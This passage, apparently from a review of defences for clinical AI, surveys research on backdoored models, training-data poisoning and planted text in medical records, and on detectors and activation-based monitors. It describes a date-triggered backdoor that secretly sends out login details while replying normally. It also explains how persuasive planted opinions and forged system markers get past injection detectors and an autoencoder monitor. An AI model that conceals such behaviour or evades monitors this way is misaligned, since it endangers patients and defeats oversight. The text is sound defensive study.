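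Testers can also try many possible triggers and look for outliers. Lelle placed various phrases in front of the input and measured whether some of them changed the model's verdict far more often than others. This separated clean from poisoned adapters perfectly when the phrases included something close to the real trigger. When they didn't, it still caught 83% to 87% of the poisoned adapters with no false alarms. A threshold set on the 1.5-billion-weight model also worked on the larger one, so this approach transfers between models better than reading weights does. It had more trouble with a trigger built from common English words, and one of its two measures failed entirely on that trigger.

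Some triggers aren't in the text. In *SilentCall* (2026), the backdoor became active when the system's date was in 2026, and the model then secretly sent out login details while giving the user a normal reply. A hospital that tested such a model in December 2025 would have found nothing wrong, but its system would have been compromised in January. Testers could check for this particular trigger by setting the system's clock forward.

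### Checking where the data and weights came from

Finding poisoned examples before training would make much of this unnecessary, but they are hard to recognise. If 250 of 100,000 examples were poisoned, a reviewer would need to read about 1,200 at random for a 95% chance of seeing at least one, and might not notice anything odd about it.

Automatic screening has also done badly. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three statistical filters and a language model judge on poisoned examples that looked like ordinary training material. Most configurations found none of them. The best had an F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, of 0.378. If the two had been equal, it would have caught 38% of the poisoned examples, and 38% of the examples it flagged would have been poisoned. That attack was meant to extract confidential data, but poisoned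 medical answers can look just as ordinary. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports an attack that could survive screening even when the defenders knew exactly how it worked and what it was meant to achieve.

The alternative is to record who supplied each part of the data and the model, and who changed it. Han and colleagues propose comparing the hash of a model's weights with the hash of the original, which would expose even their own edits that each changed a single fact. Legitimate fine-tuning also changes the hash, so the comparison works only for a copy that is supposed to be identical. To cover legitimate changes, they suggest logging every update in a record that nobody can alter afterwards, and requiring each new version to pass automated medical tests. They had not tried this on a large scale.

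Such a record would help most after someone finds a fault, because the hospital could trace the fault to one update and return to the previous version. The record can't show that the original model was clean. The supplier Practice Fusion took money for its opioid alerts, and its digital signature on them would still have been genuine. *Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models*, a review of health care applications, notes that in 2026 the public sites where developers share models and adapters still lacked strong records of origin, signatures and automatic checks for backdoors.

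### Models that a hospital can only rent

Most of these methods require the file with the weights, which a hospital that rents a closed model over the internet doesn't have.

| Method | What it needs | Possible with a rented closed model? |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing hashes | Model file, hash of the original | No |
| Screening training data | The training data | Only for data the hospital supplies |
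| Maximum norm | Weights, a comparable clean model | No |
| Detector of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues | Weights, hundreds of clean and poisoned adapters | No |
| Naming the trigger (Khilar) | Weights, original model, about five clean fine-tuned versions | No |
| Microsoft's scanner | Weights, but no clean model and no guess at the trigger | No |
| Trying possible triggers (Lelle) | Many test questions, a rough guess at the trigger, some clean models to set the threshold | Yes |
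| Paraphrasing questions | Test questions | Yes, but unreliable |
| Testing the clinical task | Cases with known answers | Yes, but likely to miss a backdoor |

The provider could run all of these checks itself. A hospital could require this in the contract and ask for the results, but it would then be trusting the company that had the best opportunity to tamper with the model. If the hospital has the rented model fine-tuned on its own letters, it can at least control who handles those letters and keep an exact copy of what it sent.

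A hospital can also keep a set of questions with known answers and test the model on them after every update. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) combines this with a comparison between the model's answers and those of a trusted baseline. The combination was right in 92.5% of cases and raised no false alarms, but the test involved only one backdoored model. For a summariser, the most useful questions would test for omissions that could kill someone. The hospital might keep a hundred old discharge letters for patients on blood thinners, vary the clinic, the date and the wording, and count how often the drug is missing from the summary.

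## Can malicious text be found in what the model reads?

Even if a model is sound, an attacker may have added text to any of the new letters, documents and images it reads every day. A hospital can screen this material before the model reads it. Screening doesn't require access to the model's weights, so it also works with a rented model.

### Detectors that look for orders

The kind of detector that needs the least computation is a classifier, a small model trained on labelled examples to tell harmless text from malicious text. Meta's PromptGuard 2 has 86 million weights and checks 512 tokens in about a tenth of a second. Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025), in *LlamaFirewall*, report that it detects 97.5% of attacks in English at a false-positive rate of 1%, compared with 21.2% for the previous version.

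Part of the improvement came from targeting a narrower range of attacks. The previous version was meant to recognise any attempt to divert a model from its task, but it raised too many false alarms because it had no information about the task. PromptGuard 2 targets explicit techniques, such as telling a model to disregard its instructions, which tend to follow recognisable patterns. This narrower range suits medicine because discharge letters are full of legitimate orders to take one tablet, stop another and repeat a blood test in two weeks, so a detector that flagged every order would flag nearly every letter.

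Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *DataSentinel*, use a language model's weakness for planted instructions to detect them. Their program tells a separate model to repeat a random seven-character key and ignore the text that follows, which might be a discharge letter. If the letter contains no instructions for a model, the key should appear in the output. If it does contain some, the model may follow them and fail to repeat the key:

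letter flagged = key missing from the output

To make this more reliable, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the separate model to be unusually easy to distract. They alternated between optimising planted text to escape detection and adjusting the model to catch it. In tests on seven ordinary language tasks, such as summarising and spam detection, the detector flagged at most 1% of clean texts and missed at most 7% of existing attacks.

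In *PromptArmor*, Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used a general-purpose language model, without special training, to check whether a text contained planted instructions and to quote any it found. A program then deleted the quoted passages so that the main model could continue its task. They tested this on AgentDojo, a collection of 629 attacks on AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) in areas such as banking and travel. Attacks succeeded 54.5% of the time without a defence and never when GPT-4.1 did the checking. GPT-4.1 missed 0.13% of the contaminated texts and wrongly flagged 0.56% of the clean ones. The older GPT-3.5 missed 15.7% and wrongly flagged 11.2%, so the method depends heavily on the checking model.

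Shi and colleagues also tried DataSentinel on AgentDojo, where it missed 48.8% of the contaminated texts, far more than in its developers' own tests. A hospital therefore can't assume a detector's published accuracy will hold for its own letters, especially since neither AgentDojo nor DataSentinel's seven tasks involve medical records.

### Why a colleague's opinion gets through

An attacker who wants a summary to omit a patient's blood thinner could order the summariser to leave it out, or could add a paragraph in which a supposed specialist explains that the patient no longer needs the drug. All three detectors have a good chance of catching the order, but the specialist's paragraph contains none of the phrasing that PromptGuard 2 learned to recognise. It also gives DataSentinel's model no competing task, so the model should still repeat the key. PromptArmor's model looks for text that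 conflicts with the user's request, and an opinion about the patient's treatment doesn't conflict with a request for a summary.

Liu and colleagues found a similar weakness outside medicine when they optimised planted text to evade their detector. The detector missed at most 6% of these texts for most tasks, but it missed 87% when the system's real task and the planted task were both to judge whether a text was positive or negative. In that case the attacker had to change only the model's answer, not its task, and the same is true of an attacker who plants a false medical opinion.

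### Several agents and one record

Some experimental medical systems have several models discuss a case before deciding, which might seem to offer protection. In *The Model Knows Better*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner tested two of these systems, in which each agent is a language model with a clinical role. MDAgents gives simple cases to one clinician agent and more complex ones to one or more teams. In MedAgents, agents playing experts in different fields first study the case separately. They then merge their views into a report, which they vote on and revise until they all agree.

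The researchers used 591 case questions from MedQA, a collection of medical licensing questions. They added to each patient's record a passage arguing for a randomly chosen wrong answer. Of the eight kinds of passage they tried, two gave the model orders and six used persuasion, such as citing an invented study or reporting a consensus among specialists. An attack succeeded if a model that had answered correctly without the passage switched to the attacker's answer.

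With Qwen3.8-27B, the attacks succeeded in 28.7% of cases against a single model, 26.8% against MDAgents and 21.7% against MedAgents. With Llama 3.3 70B, they succeeded in 52.2% of cases against a single model and 60.9% against MDAgents, so working as a group made Llama easier to mislead.

Discussion helps when agents make mistakes on different cases, because the others can outvote the one that is wrong. If five agents each independently adopted the attacker's answer in 28.7% of cases, a majority would adopt it in only about 15%. The rate for MDAgents was nearly twice that. Part of the gap may come from cases that MDAgents gives to a single agent, but the main reason is probably that all the agents read the same planted passage. In MDAgents with Llama, most of a team agreed on a wrong answer in about a fifth of records without an attack and almost two thirds of records with one. In the attacked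 records, that wrong answer was almost always the attacker's.

A second agent's opinion would be more useful if that agent read a record the attacker had not altered. If the malicious text might be in a retrieved guideline, a hospital could have one agent work without the guideline. But agents that all read the same forged discharge letter have no clean copy to check it against.

### How the detectors did on medical text

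Sakib and colleagues also tested existing defences on these attacks. The table gives the attack success rate against MDAgents with Llama, averaged separately over the two attacks that gave orders and the six that used persuasion. The last row shows their own defence, which checks the judgements in a record against the patient's findings.

| Defence | Orders | Persuasion | All eight attacks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
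| None | 98% | 48% | 60.9% |
| Warning in the prompt | 98% | 49% | 61.1% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 74% | 48% | 54.7% |
| DataSentinel | 14% | 45% | 37.0% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 0% | 48% | 36.3% |
| PromptArmor | 2% | 31% | 23.9% |
| Checking judgements | 15% | 5% | 7.4% |

PromptGuard 2 stopped every attack that gave orders but had no effect on the six that used persuasion. Its figures and DataSentinel's overstate how useful the detectors would be on a ward, because the system gives no answer when either one flags a record. Meta-SecAlign, a version of Llama trained to ignore instructions in its data, did little against persuasion and lowered accuracy on clean cases from 81.4% to 61.9%.

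PromptArmor did somewhat better on persuasion. It stopped nearly all attacks in which a self-described specialist gave a verdict, but a note reporting a specialist consensus still succeeded in 43.5% of cases, down from 53.4% without a defence. It flagged none of the planted texts taken from *MedMisBench* and MPIB, the two medical benchmarks whose falsehoods read like evidence or advice.

### Checking judgements against findings

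The models were much better at recognising the planted text when someone asked them about it directly. In records where a model had followed the text, the same model rejected it 84% to 89% of the time when asked whether the patient's findings supported it. Sakib and colleagues therefore moved this question into a separate check. It follows a common way of writing medical notes, which keeps what the patient reports and what examinations show apart from the clinician's assessment and plan. The check runs after the system has made a first decision:

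1. A small language model labels each sentence of the record as a finding or a judgement. Findings include symptoms, test results and past events. Judgements include diagnoses, recommendations and general medical claims, and a sentence that mixes the two counts as a judgement.
2. A larger model reads the judgements and determines whether any of them supports the system's decision or rules out an alternative. If none does, the decision stands.
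3. If one does, the larger model tests every judgement against the findings and its own medical knowledge. It doesn't see the system's decision, and its instructions are to disregard who supposedly made each claim.
4. A program deletes the judgements that fail, and the system decides again from what remains. If every judgement passes, the first decision stands.

One example is a newborn exposed to HIV. Without an attack, MDAgents recommends zidovudine, a drug given to prevent infection. When the record contains a planted note that attributes a different recommendation to expert consensus, MDAgents recommends only reassurance and follow-up.

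In the first step, the small model labels the planted note as a judgement, along with a true statement that a detectable viral load (measurable virus in the blood) puts the newborn at high risk. The planted note supports the decision to reassure, so the check continues. The statement about risk then passes the third step, but the note fails because the findings don't support it. The supposed consensus behind the note makes no difference, since the check ignores the source of a claim. The program deletes the note but keeps the true statement, and MDAgents again recommends zidovudine.

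Across all eight attacks on MedQA, the check cut the success rate against MDAgents from 26.8% to 3.7% with Qwen and from 60.9% to 7.4% with Llama. Accuracy on cases without an attack hardly changed, from 89.3% to 89.0% with Qwen and from 81.4% to 81.2% with Llama. In a smaller test with MedGemma, a model with additional medical training, the check cut the success rate against MDAgents from 53.7% to 6.0%. It also makes attackers who know about it, or who can keep revising their text, succeed less often, but it doesn't stop all of them.

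These results depend on the first step, which separates findings from judgements. When the researchers left it out, the planted text became part of the evidence for its own claims. In a test on 100 cases, the note about expert consensus then succeeded 33% to 40% of the time, up from 10% with the full check. The second step mainly saves work. Without it, the system had to decide again 70% to 93% more often, which did not reduce the success rate of attacks.

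Most failures occur in the third step. Averaged over the systems, models and benchmarks, the small model in the first step correctly labelled the planted text as a judgement in 97% of the records where the attack had worked. The second step passed on 96% of those records, and the third rejected the planted text in 87% of the records it received. The three steps together remove the planted text in about 81% (0.97 × 0.96 × 0.87) of the records where the attack had worked. A better model in the third step would help more than improving either of the other steps.

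When the malicious text gave orders, 15% of attacks succeeded against the check and none succeeded against PromptGuard 2. Used together, PromptGuard 2 could catch the orders and the check could handle most of the persuasion, but Sakib and colleagues did not test that combination.

### When the colleague was right

The check can also delete a true judgement. The researchers tested this by adding notes that were written like the planted ones but supported the correct answer. With Qwen, these notes raised MDAgents' accuracy on MedQA from 89% to 98% without the check, but only to 93% with it. On the hardest set of questions, they raised accuracy from 37% to 83% without the check, but only to 52% with it. The check therefore removed more than half of the gain on MedQA and about two thirds on the hardest questions.

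This happens because the check keeps a judgement only if the model can confirm it. Of the deleted true notes that led to a wrong answer, 92% concerned questions that the system also got wrong without the note. In a hospital, the advice most at risk would be a specialist's correct opinion about a disease the model knows little about. The model's lack of knowledge may be the reason the doctor asked for that opinion. As Sakib and colleagues suggest, giving the check access to trusted medical sources could reduce the loss of true notes.

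A hospital could also show disputed judgements to a doctor before deleting anything. This would take staff time, but it would preserve good advice and alert someone to a possible attack. The doctor would still have to find out where the sentence came from, because a colleague's honest mistake can also fail the test.

The check also assumes that the findings in a record are true. If an attacker changes a laboratory result, the check will test the judgements against the false value. Past diagnoses and medicines also count as findings, so the invented diabetes in the London patient's record could have served as evidence for further wrong treatment. False findings have to be detected at the source, for example by comparing the record with the laboratory's own system.

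The check uses about 8,000 tokens per record and costs about $2 per 1,000 records, so checking 200 patients a day would cost about 40 cents. These figures are for exam questions, which are much shorter than real patient records. The small model labels one sentence at a time, so a record ten times as long would take about ten times as many calls. Real records also spread judgements over many notes by different people, and the researchers have not tested how well the check works on such records.

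### Documents the system looks up

A system will retrieve a forged document only if the document looks relevant to the question. A crude way for an attacker to ensure this is to repeat the likely question in the document. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025), a study of health questions, notes that people and automatic filters can easily spot this repetition. The study therefore used natural-sounding documents that such filters would have trouble catching.

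*RAGuard* (2026) describes a filter that checks a document's effect instead of its wording. The system first answers the question with all the retrieved documents. It then answers again several times, leaving out a different document each time, and measures how much the answer and the model's uncertainty change. With five documents, it has to produce six answers. Suppose one of five documents on treating a blood clot is forged and leads the system to advise against blood thinners. If the advice returns to normal only when the forgery is left out, that document deserves a closer look.

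The filter needs no examples of earlier attacks, which should help against unfamiliar ones. However, it was evaluated on general factual questions. In medicine, a genuine guideline update may be the only document that contradicts four outdated ones. Leaving it out would also change the answer, so the filter could mistake it for an attack. The filter could also miss forged documents that support one another, because leaving out any one of them might change nothing.

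A simpler approach is to have a small model remove suspicious instructions from retrieved documents. Lee, Jang and Choi tested this with 13 models on the MPIB benchmark. By the benchmark's own grading, which is open to doubt, the average share of severely harmful answers to indirect attacks fell only from 28.0% to 25.2%. Eight models improved, three stayed the same and two got worse. They regard these filters as a way of studying the problem, not as protection a hospital could rely on.

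Checking judgements worked better on the same benchmark, but not as well as it did on exam questions. For MDAgents with Qwen, Sakib and colleagues report that it reduced the share of answers with at least moderate harm from 26.5% to 14.1%. It may have worked less well than on exam questions because the benchmark's indirect attacks concern general information and guidelines, so the check has few findings about a particular patient to test them against.

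Screening can also do harm when the documents are sound. *Learning When to Trust Medical Knowledge* (2026) compared several ways of handling medical evidence, including retrieving it, verifying it and reconciling contradictions. None was safe for both clean and poisoned material. A program that learned to choose a method for each case matched the best alternative on average and did far better in the worst conditions. But it needs training cases with known answers, which a hospital would have to collect or buy.

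### Questions that users type

When the attacker is the user, the detector has to screen the question. In *CARES*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) collected more than 18,000 medical prompts, some harmless and some harmful. They disguised many of the prompts as role-play or a series of indirect questions, or by replacing suspicious words with innocuous ones. They then trained a classifier to identify the type of disguise, so that the software could warn the model about it.

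The classifier was right in 97.7% of validation cases. The warnings helped weaker models such as Claude 3.5 Haiku considerably, but made little difference to GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3. The training and test prompts came from the same collection and used the same three disguises, so the result doesn't show that the classifier would recognise a new disguise.

A disguise also doesn't prove bad intent, since Chen and colleagues disguised harmless questions too. Blocking every disguised prompt would turn away people with harmless questions, whereas a warning still lets the model answer. The classifier screens only what users ask, so it doesn't protect against a forged letter or guideline.

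Lee, Jang and Choi tested a filter that rewrites the user's question to remove commands to the model while keeping the medical content. It reduced severe harm from direct attacks for all 13 models, but the average rate fell only from 79.9% to 69.3%, so much of the harmful content evidently remains after rewriting.

### Text and changes hidden in images

A program can read some text that people can't see. For example, software that extracts text from a PDF will recover white letters on a white background, and PromptGuard 2 can then scan them. A difference between the extracted text and the visible text would itself be suspicious.

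Malicious text is harder to find in scans and photographs, because it is part of the picture. PromptGuard 2 accepts only text, and Chennabasappa and colleagues list protection for images as future work. A hospital could first run text-recognition software on every image and pass the result to a text detector. Medical scans usually carry only a few kinds of text, such as a name, a date, measurements and a marker for left or right, so a whole sentence would stand out. But the software would have to read faint text at least as well as the model does, because in Clusmann and colleagues' tests on cancer images, faint text misled some models about as often as conspicuous text. In surgical video, the software would have to check every frame, because text that appeared only briefly at the start still reduced accuracy in Zhang and colleagues' experiment.

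Text recognition can't detect an attack that changes the picture without adding words. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, showed that subtly altered images paired with misleading reports could degrade a system's diagnoses even when they made up less than 1% of its reference collection. Comparing an image's hash with the hash of the scanner's saved copy would reveal any later change, visible or not. This works only if the original hash reaches the hospital by a route the attacker can't alter and no software compresses or converts the image along the way.

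## Does a model's internal state show that it has been manipulated?

Planted text that gets past every scanner may still leave traces in the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. A language model has layers, usually several dozen, and each layer updates the activations for every token. Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, has 62 layers, each with 5,376 activations per token. A small program can learn to recognise some of the traces, though nobody could spot an attacker's influence by looking at the raw numbers.

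### Drawing a line between clean and tampered text

The simplest such program is a linear probe. Researchers first used probes to find out what information a model's activations contain and later turned them into safety monitors, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). A probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

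z = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here h₁ to hₙ are the activations, w₁ to wₙ are the weights, b is a constant and p is the estimated probability that the text contains an injection. The probe usually raises an alarm when p exceeds 0.5, which happens when z is above zero.

Suppose there are only two activations, with weights of 2 and −1, and that b is −1. A clean letter with activations of 0.5 and 1 gives z = −1 and p = 0.27. A tampered letter with activations of 2 and 0.5 gives z = 2.5 and p = 0.92. On a chart with one activation on each axis, the points where z = 0 form a straight line. Training moves that line until it separates the clean letters from the tampered ones as well as possible.

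Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PIShield*, trained a probe of this kind on 10,000 clean texts and 10,000 texts with inserted instructions. Most of the material came from Wikipedia and a public collection of everyday requests. The probe uses the activations at the last token, which depend on all the preceding text. The researchers tried every layer of a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, and kept the one that worked best on examples they had set aside.

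On average, PIShield's probe wrongly flagged 0.5% of clean texts and missed 1.4% of attacks, and it took about 0.03 seconds per text. On the same tests, DataSentinel wrongly flagged every long document and PromptArmor missed 46% of attacks. Both had done far better in their developers' own tests, so PIShield may also do worse when someone else tests it.

The probe detects whether a text contains an instruction. It worked only on models trained to follow instructions, and no layer of a version without that training gave good results. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that harmless instructions can cause false alarms, which would be a problem with discharge letters because they routinely contain such instructions. They tested no medical records. The probe would probably miss a planted specialist opinion that contains no instruction.

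### What a probe may learn instead

A probe learns whatever separates its training examples, which may not be the attack. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, examined probes on six open models working as agents on tasks such as reading emails and files. In the usual test, the clean examples come from other moments in the same attacked conversations, so they differ from the attacks in position and text length. A program that used only seven numbers describing position and length, without access to the model, reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98.

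Kale and Vishwanath then tested the probes on harmless text at the same point in the same conversation. They also trained new probes on additional pairs of examples that differed only in whether they contained an attack. The table gives the share of harmless cases that a typical probe flagged:

| Harmless case | Usual training | Training with matched pairs |
|---|---:|---:|
| Same conversation without the planted text | 80% | 17% |
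| Harmless notice in the attack's format | 98% | 11% |
| Harmless instruction to a person | 90% | 33% |

The new probes still caught a median of 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, but they also still flagged a third of harmless instructions, such as a reminder to bring a laptop to a workshop. The training examples included no such instructions, so a hospital might do better by training a probe on its own letters, with and without planted text.

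A probe trained on other applications could miss many attacks. The new probes flagged only 58% of attacks written as plain text in applications that were absent from the training data. Unfamiliar types of attack may be less of a problem than unfamiliar applications. *BASIS* (2026) reports that on one model, a probe trained on any one of six types of injection also detected the other five, though none of these attacks was designed to evade it.

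Other detectors read activations for signs of an unsafe request. Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *HiddenDetect*, measured how closely a model's activations resembled the ones that accompany words of refusal, such as "sorry" and "cannot". Their measure is the cosine similarity between the activations h, translated into scores for each word, and a list r that marks the refusal words:

similarity = (h · r) ÷ (‖h‖ ‖r‖)

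A higher value means the activations point more strongly towards a refusal. The method needs no training, and it averaged AUROCs of 0.922, 0.903 and 0.826 on three models that process images and text. *LLM Safety From Within* (Jiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes SIREN, which uses probes to pick out the most informative activations in every layer and combines them in a small classifier. SIREN's best average F1 score for detecting harmful content was 86.7, compared with 83.4 for a dedicated filter built on the same model, and SIREN had 250 times fewer trainable weights than the filter.

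Neither method is designed for an attack that makes a summary leave out a blood thinner. A model would not normally refuse a request to write a short, positive summary, and the resulting text contains no harmful words.

### Turning activations into words

All of these detectors return a score, and a pharmacist who receives an alarm with a value of 0.93 can't tell from it what might be wrong with the summary. A natural-language autoencoder instead describes the activations in English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues developed it at Anthropic and describe it in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). One language model, the verbalizer, turns a token's activations into a short description, and a second, the reconstructor, tries to recover the activations from that description alone.

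Nobody knows the correct description of a set of activations, so the developers can't train the verbalizer on right answers. They proceed as follows:

1. They run many texts through the model under study and save activations from one layer.
2. Claude, Anthropic's own language model, reads the same texts and writes down what a model would probably be taking into account at that point. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to do the reverse. Without this preparation, the verbalizer produces nonsense.
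3. The verbalizer then writes several descriptions of the same activations, and the reconstructor works from each of them. Training makes the verbalizer more likely to write the kind of description that led to the closest match. At the same time, it adjusts the reconstructor to reduce the remaining error.

The error is the squared distance between the original activations h and the reconstructed ones ĥ, averaged over many examples. The developers compare it with the error they would get by always guessing the average activations h̄:

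share of variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖² ÷ average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

A value of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the descriptions did not help. For Gemma-3-27B, the value rose from 0.38 to 0.71 during the third step. Training rewards descriptions that improve the reconstruction, whether or not they are true.

### A test on discharge letters and medical images

In *What the model knows but does not say*, Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026) used this autoencoder to look for attacks on clinical tasks. They took 50 discharge letters from an American hospital and 19 medical images, including CT scans and photographs of skin. Gemma-3-27B's two tasks were to summarise the patient's main conditions and to recommend a drug for high blood pressure.

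In the summary task, the attack was meant to replace every diagnosis with general reassurance. In the drug task, it was meant to make the model favour nifedipine and aspirin while presenting the choice as neutral. The planted text either imitated a hospital style guide or forged the markers that separate system instructions from the rest of the model's input. Each case was also run without an attack.

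After the model had written its answer, the researchers ran it again on the input and answer together. They saved the activations for every token of the answer from a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. They used Anthropic's published verbalizer to describe each token's activations, then joined the descriptions into one text. Another language model, GPT-oss-120b, judged this text and the answer separately for signs of an injection.

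The judge never saw the letter or image. If it had, the planted text could have manipulated it as well. Hauke and colleagues also did not tell the judge whether it was reading an answer or a description of the internal state, so that it would treat both alike. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that verbalizers sometimes quote the input word for word, so a fragment of the planted text could still reach the judge.

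| Attack on Gemma-3-27B | Planted text | Flagged from internal state | Flagged from answer |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Omission, letters | Style guide | 49 of 50 | 2 of 50 |
| Omission, letters | Forged markers | 45 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
| Omission, images | Style guide | 18 of 19 | 4 of 19 |
| Omission, images | Forged markers | 15 of 19 | 6 of 19 |
| Drug, letters | Style guide | 39 of 50 | 12 of 50 |
| Drug, letters | Forged markers | 7 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
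| Drug, images | Style guide | 18 of 19 | 10 of 19 |
| Drug, images | Forged markers | 15 of 19 | 4 of 19 |
| None, letters (both tasks) | None | 2 of 100 | 2 of 100 |
| None, images (both tasks) | None | 1 of 38 | 1 of 38 |

The judge found significantly more attacks from the internal state in all eight conditions. In one omission case, the clean summary named a kidney cancer, while the attacked one contained only reassurance. The description of the internal state included "affirming positive, reassuring language throughout", which revealed the attack.

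The figures for the answers are low partly because the judge was not shown the letter. A reassuring summary looks normal on its own, but anyone who checked it against the letter would notice that it left out a cancer. The comparison therefore shows that the internal state reveals more than the answer alone, but it does not show that the internal state reveals more than the answer and the letter together.

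The omission attack was also crude. It removed every diagnosis and imposed a distinctive tone, one of the things the judge was told to look for. The experiment did not include an attack that dropped one blood thinner from an otherwise accurate summary, which might leave a much fainter trace.

### The attacks it missed

The monitor did worst against the most successful attack. When forged markers in a letter promoted nifedipine, the model recommended it in all 50 cases. The judge flagged only 7 of these cases when reading the internal state and none when reading the answer. It also flagged 1 of the 50 clean cases from the internal state, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 6% of the time, so the 7 flags are weak evidence that the monitor detected anything.

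Hauke and colleagues repeated the letter experiments with Llama-3.3-70B and its own verbalizer. These are the numbers of cases, out of 50, that the judge flagged from the internal state:

| Llama-3.3-70B | No attack | Style guide | Forged markers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Omission | 3 | 49 | 50 |
| Drug | 6 | 17 | 6 |

The omission attacks were as easy to detect as before. But in the drug task with forged markers, the judge flagged 6 attacked cases and 6 clean ones, so an alarm did not help tell them apart. With only 50 cases of each kind, the test could have missed a real difference of up to about 13 percentage points, but a difference that small would be of little use to a hospital. The judge also flagged 12% of clean cases, well above the 2% for Gemma in the same task.

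The drug attack may be harder to see because nifedipine is an ordinary treatment for high blood pressure. If the model processes the forged text as a legitimate system instruction, its activations while it writes the recommendation may closely resemble those for any other recommendation. The answers fit this explanation. When the planted text was disguised as a style guide, 30 of the 50 answers based on letters cited an "institutional prescribing note" to justify the choice. With forged markers, no answer mentioned an instruction. Hauke and colleagues did not test what caused this difference.

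A company that wanted to promote its product would probably prefer this kind of attack. The judge's instructions included product promotion, so a missing category didn't cause the failure.

The monitor sometimes detected attempts that had failed. When forged markers in images promoted nifedipine, the judge flagged 15 of 19 cases, although the model recommended the drug in only 9. In at least 6 of the flagged cases, therefore, the model's advice did not include the attacker's drug. Such alarms would still alert a hospital to attempts to tamper with its images.

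### What two physicians saw in the answers

To check the judge, Hauke and colleagues asked a second-year resident and a board-certified specialist to read 234 of Gemma's answers. The physicians worked separately, followed the same instructions as the judge, and did not know which answers came from attacked cases. Like the judge, they flagged almost none of the answers from the omission attacks.

They found more than the judge did in the part of the drug task where the attack came through an image. On average, they flagged 87% of answers for the style guide and 74% for forged markers, compared with the judge's 53% and 21%. Their rates were close to the 95% and 79% the judge flagged from the internal state, and the difference could be due to chance. For these attacks, a doctor reading the answer with suspicion would have done about as well as the autoencoder. However, the experiment with neurocritical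 care physicians showed that doctors at work rarely read with such suspicion.

The two physicians agreed with each other on 93.6% of answers, and with the judge on about 82%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance (1 is perfect, 0 is chance), was 0.78 between the physicians but only 0.36 and 0.26 between each of them and the judge. Hauke and colleagues attribute the low values to the small number of flagged answers. This is unconvincing because the physicians read the same answers and agreed far better with each other. The judge more likely failed to detect signs that the physicians noticed.

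The physicians did not read the descriptions of the internal state. All detection rates for these descriptions come from the judge's decisions, so it is unknown whether a doctor could use the descriptions to recognise an attack.

### Signs of concern before the answer

The injection experiment examined activations from the answer, so the monitor could raise an alarm only after the model had finished writing. In a smaller experiment, Hauke and colleagues tested Gemma on 20 unsafe clinical requests, such as fabricating trial data or withholding information from patients, and 20 harmless clinical questions. The verbalizer described the activations for each token of the request as well as the answer, and the judge labelled each description as neutral, a safety concern or an explicit refusal.

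The model refused 14 of the unsafe requests and complied with 6. Concern appeared in the descriptions for 11 of the 14 refused requests while the model was still reading them, and for none of the 20 harmless questions. Explicit refusal appeared for only 5 of the 14 at that stage. While the model was writing its response, explicit refusal appeared for all 14 and for none of the 6 requests it complied with.

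The early concern did not predict whether the model would refuse, because it also appeared in the 6 cases where the model complied. This could make it a useful warning, since someone else has to intervene in those cases. A system could withhold the model's answer whenever concern appeared while the model was reading.

The unsafe requests in the experiment were blatant, and there were only 20 harmless questions. None of the 20 set off the alarm, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 14%. Hauke and colleagues expect that ordinary but sensitive medical material, perhaps a note about an overdose, would also set it off. The experiment also provides little evidence about hidden attacks, because a forged letter need not contain a request that looks unsafe.

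### Does the text describe the model or the verbalizer?

A verbalizer is a language model with its own knowledge, so a plausible description may come from that knowledge rather than from the activations. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested two earlier methods for turning activations into words. On common factual questions, a model given only the original text answered 64% correctly on Llama, as well as the better method did with activations.

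Li and colleagues then trained the model under study on invented people with invented foods, sports and countries of origin. Verbalizers that had not learned these facts got none of them right. When only the verbalizer had learned the facts, it answered between 12% and 50% of questions about each attribute correctly. Those correct answers could only have come from the verbalizer, not from the model under study.

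These earlier methods lacked the reconstruction step that is meant to tie a description to the activations, but that step does not guarantee an accurate description. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes a small model's autoencoder that began its training on deliberately false summaries. After training, 99.3% of this autoencoder's claims about the text were implausible, yet it explained 68% of the variance, almost as much as one that began with sensible summaries (70%). The article also reports that for Anthropic's autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6, a much larger model, 64% of claims about a text's theme were plausible, but only 24% of claims about its details were.

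Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, found a similar difference between themes and details by using a published reconstructor to test how well descriptions matched an activation. The correct description matched better than descriptions from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. But it matched better than a copy of itself with one false claim in only 60.2% of 35 comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. A description might therefore show that a summary is unusually reassuring but be unreliable about which drug is missing.

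Other experiments suggest that the descriptions do contain information from the model. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), three versions of one model, each trained to hint at a different secret word, processed the same text. The same verbalizer gave three different descriptions, which it could not have done by only repeating the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also changed "reward" to "penalty" in some descriptions and used the reconstructor to turn the edit into a change in the activations. This made Claude Opus 4.6 behave more as if it would lose points for the answer it had previously favoured.

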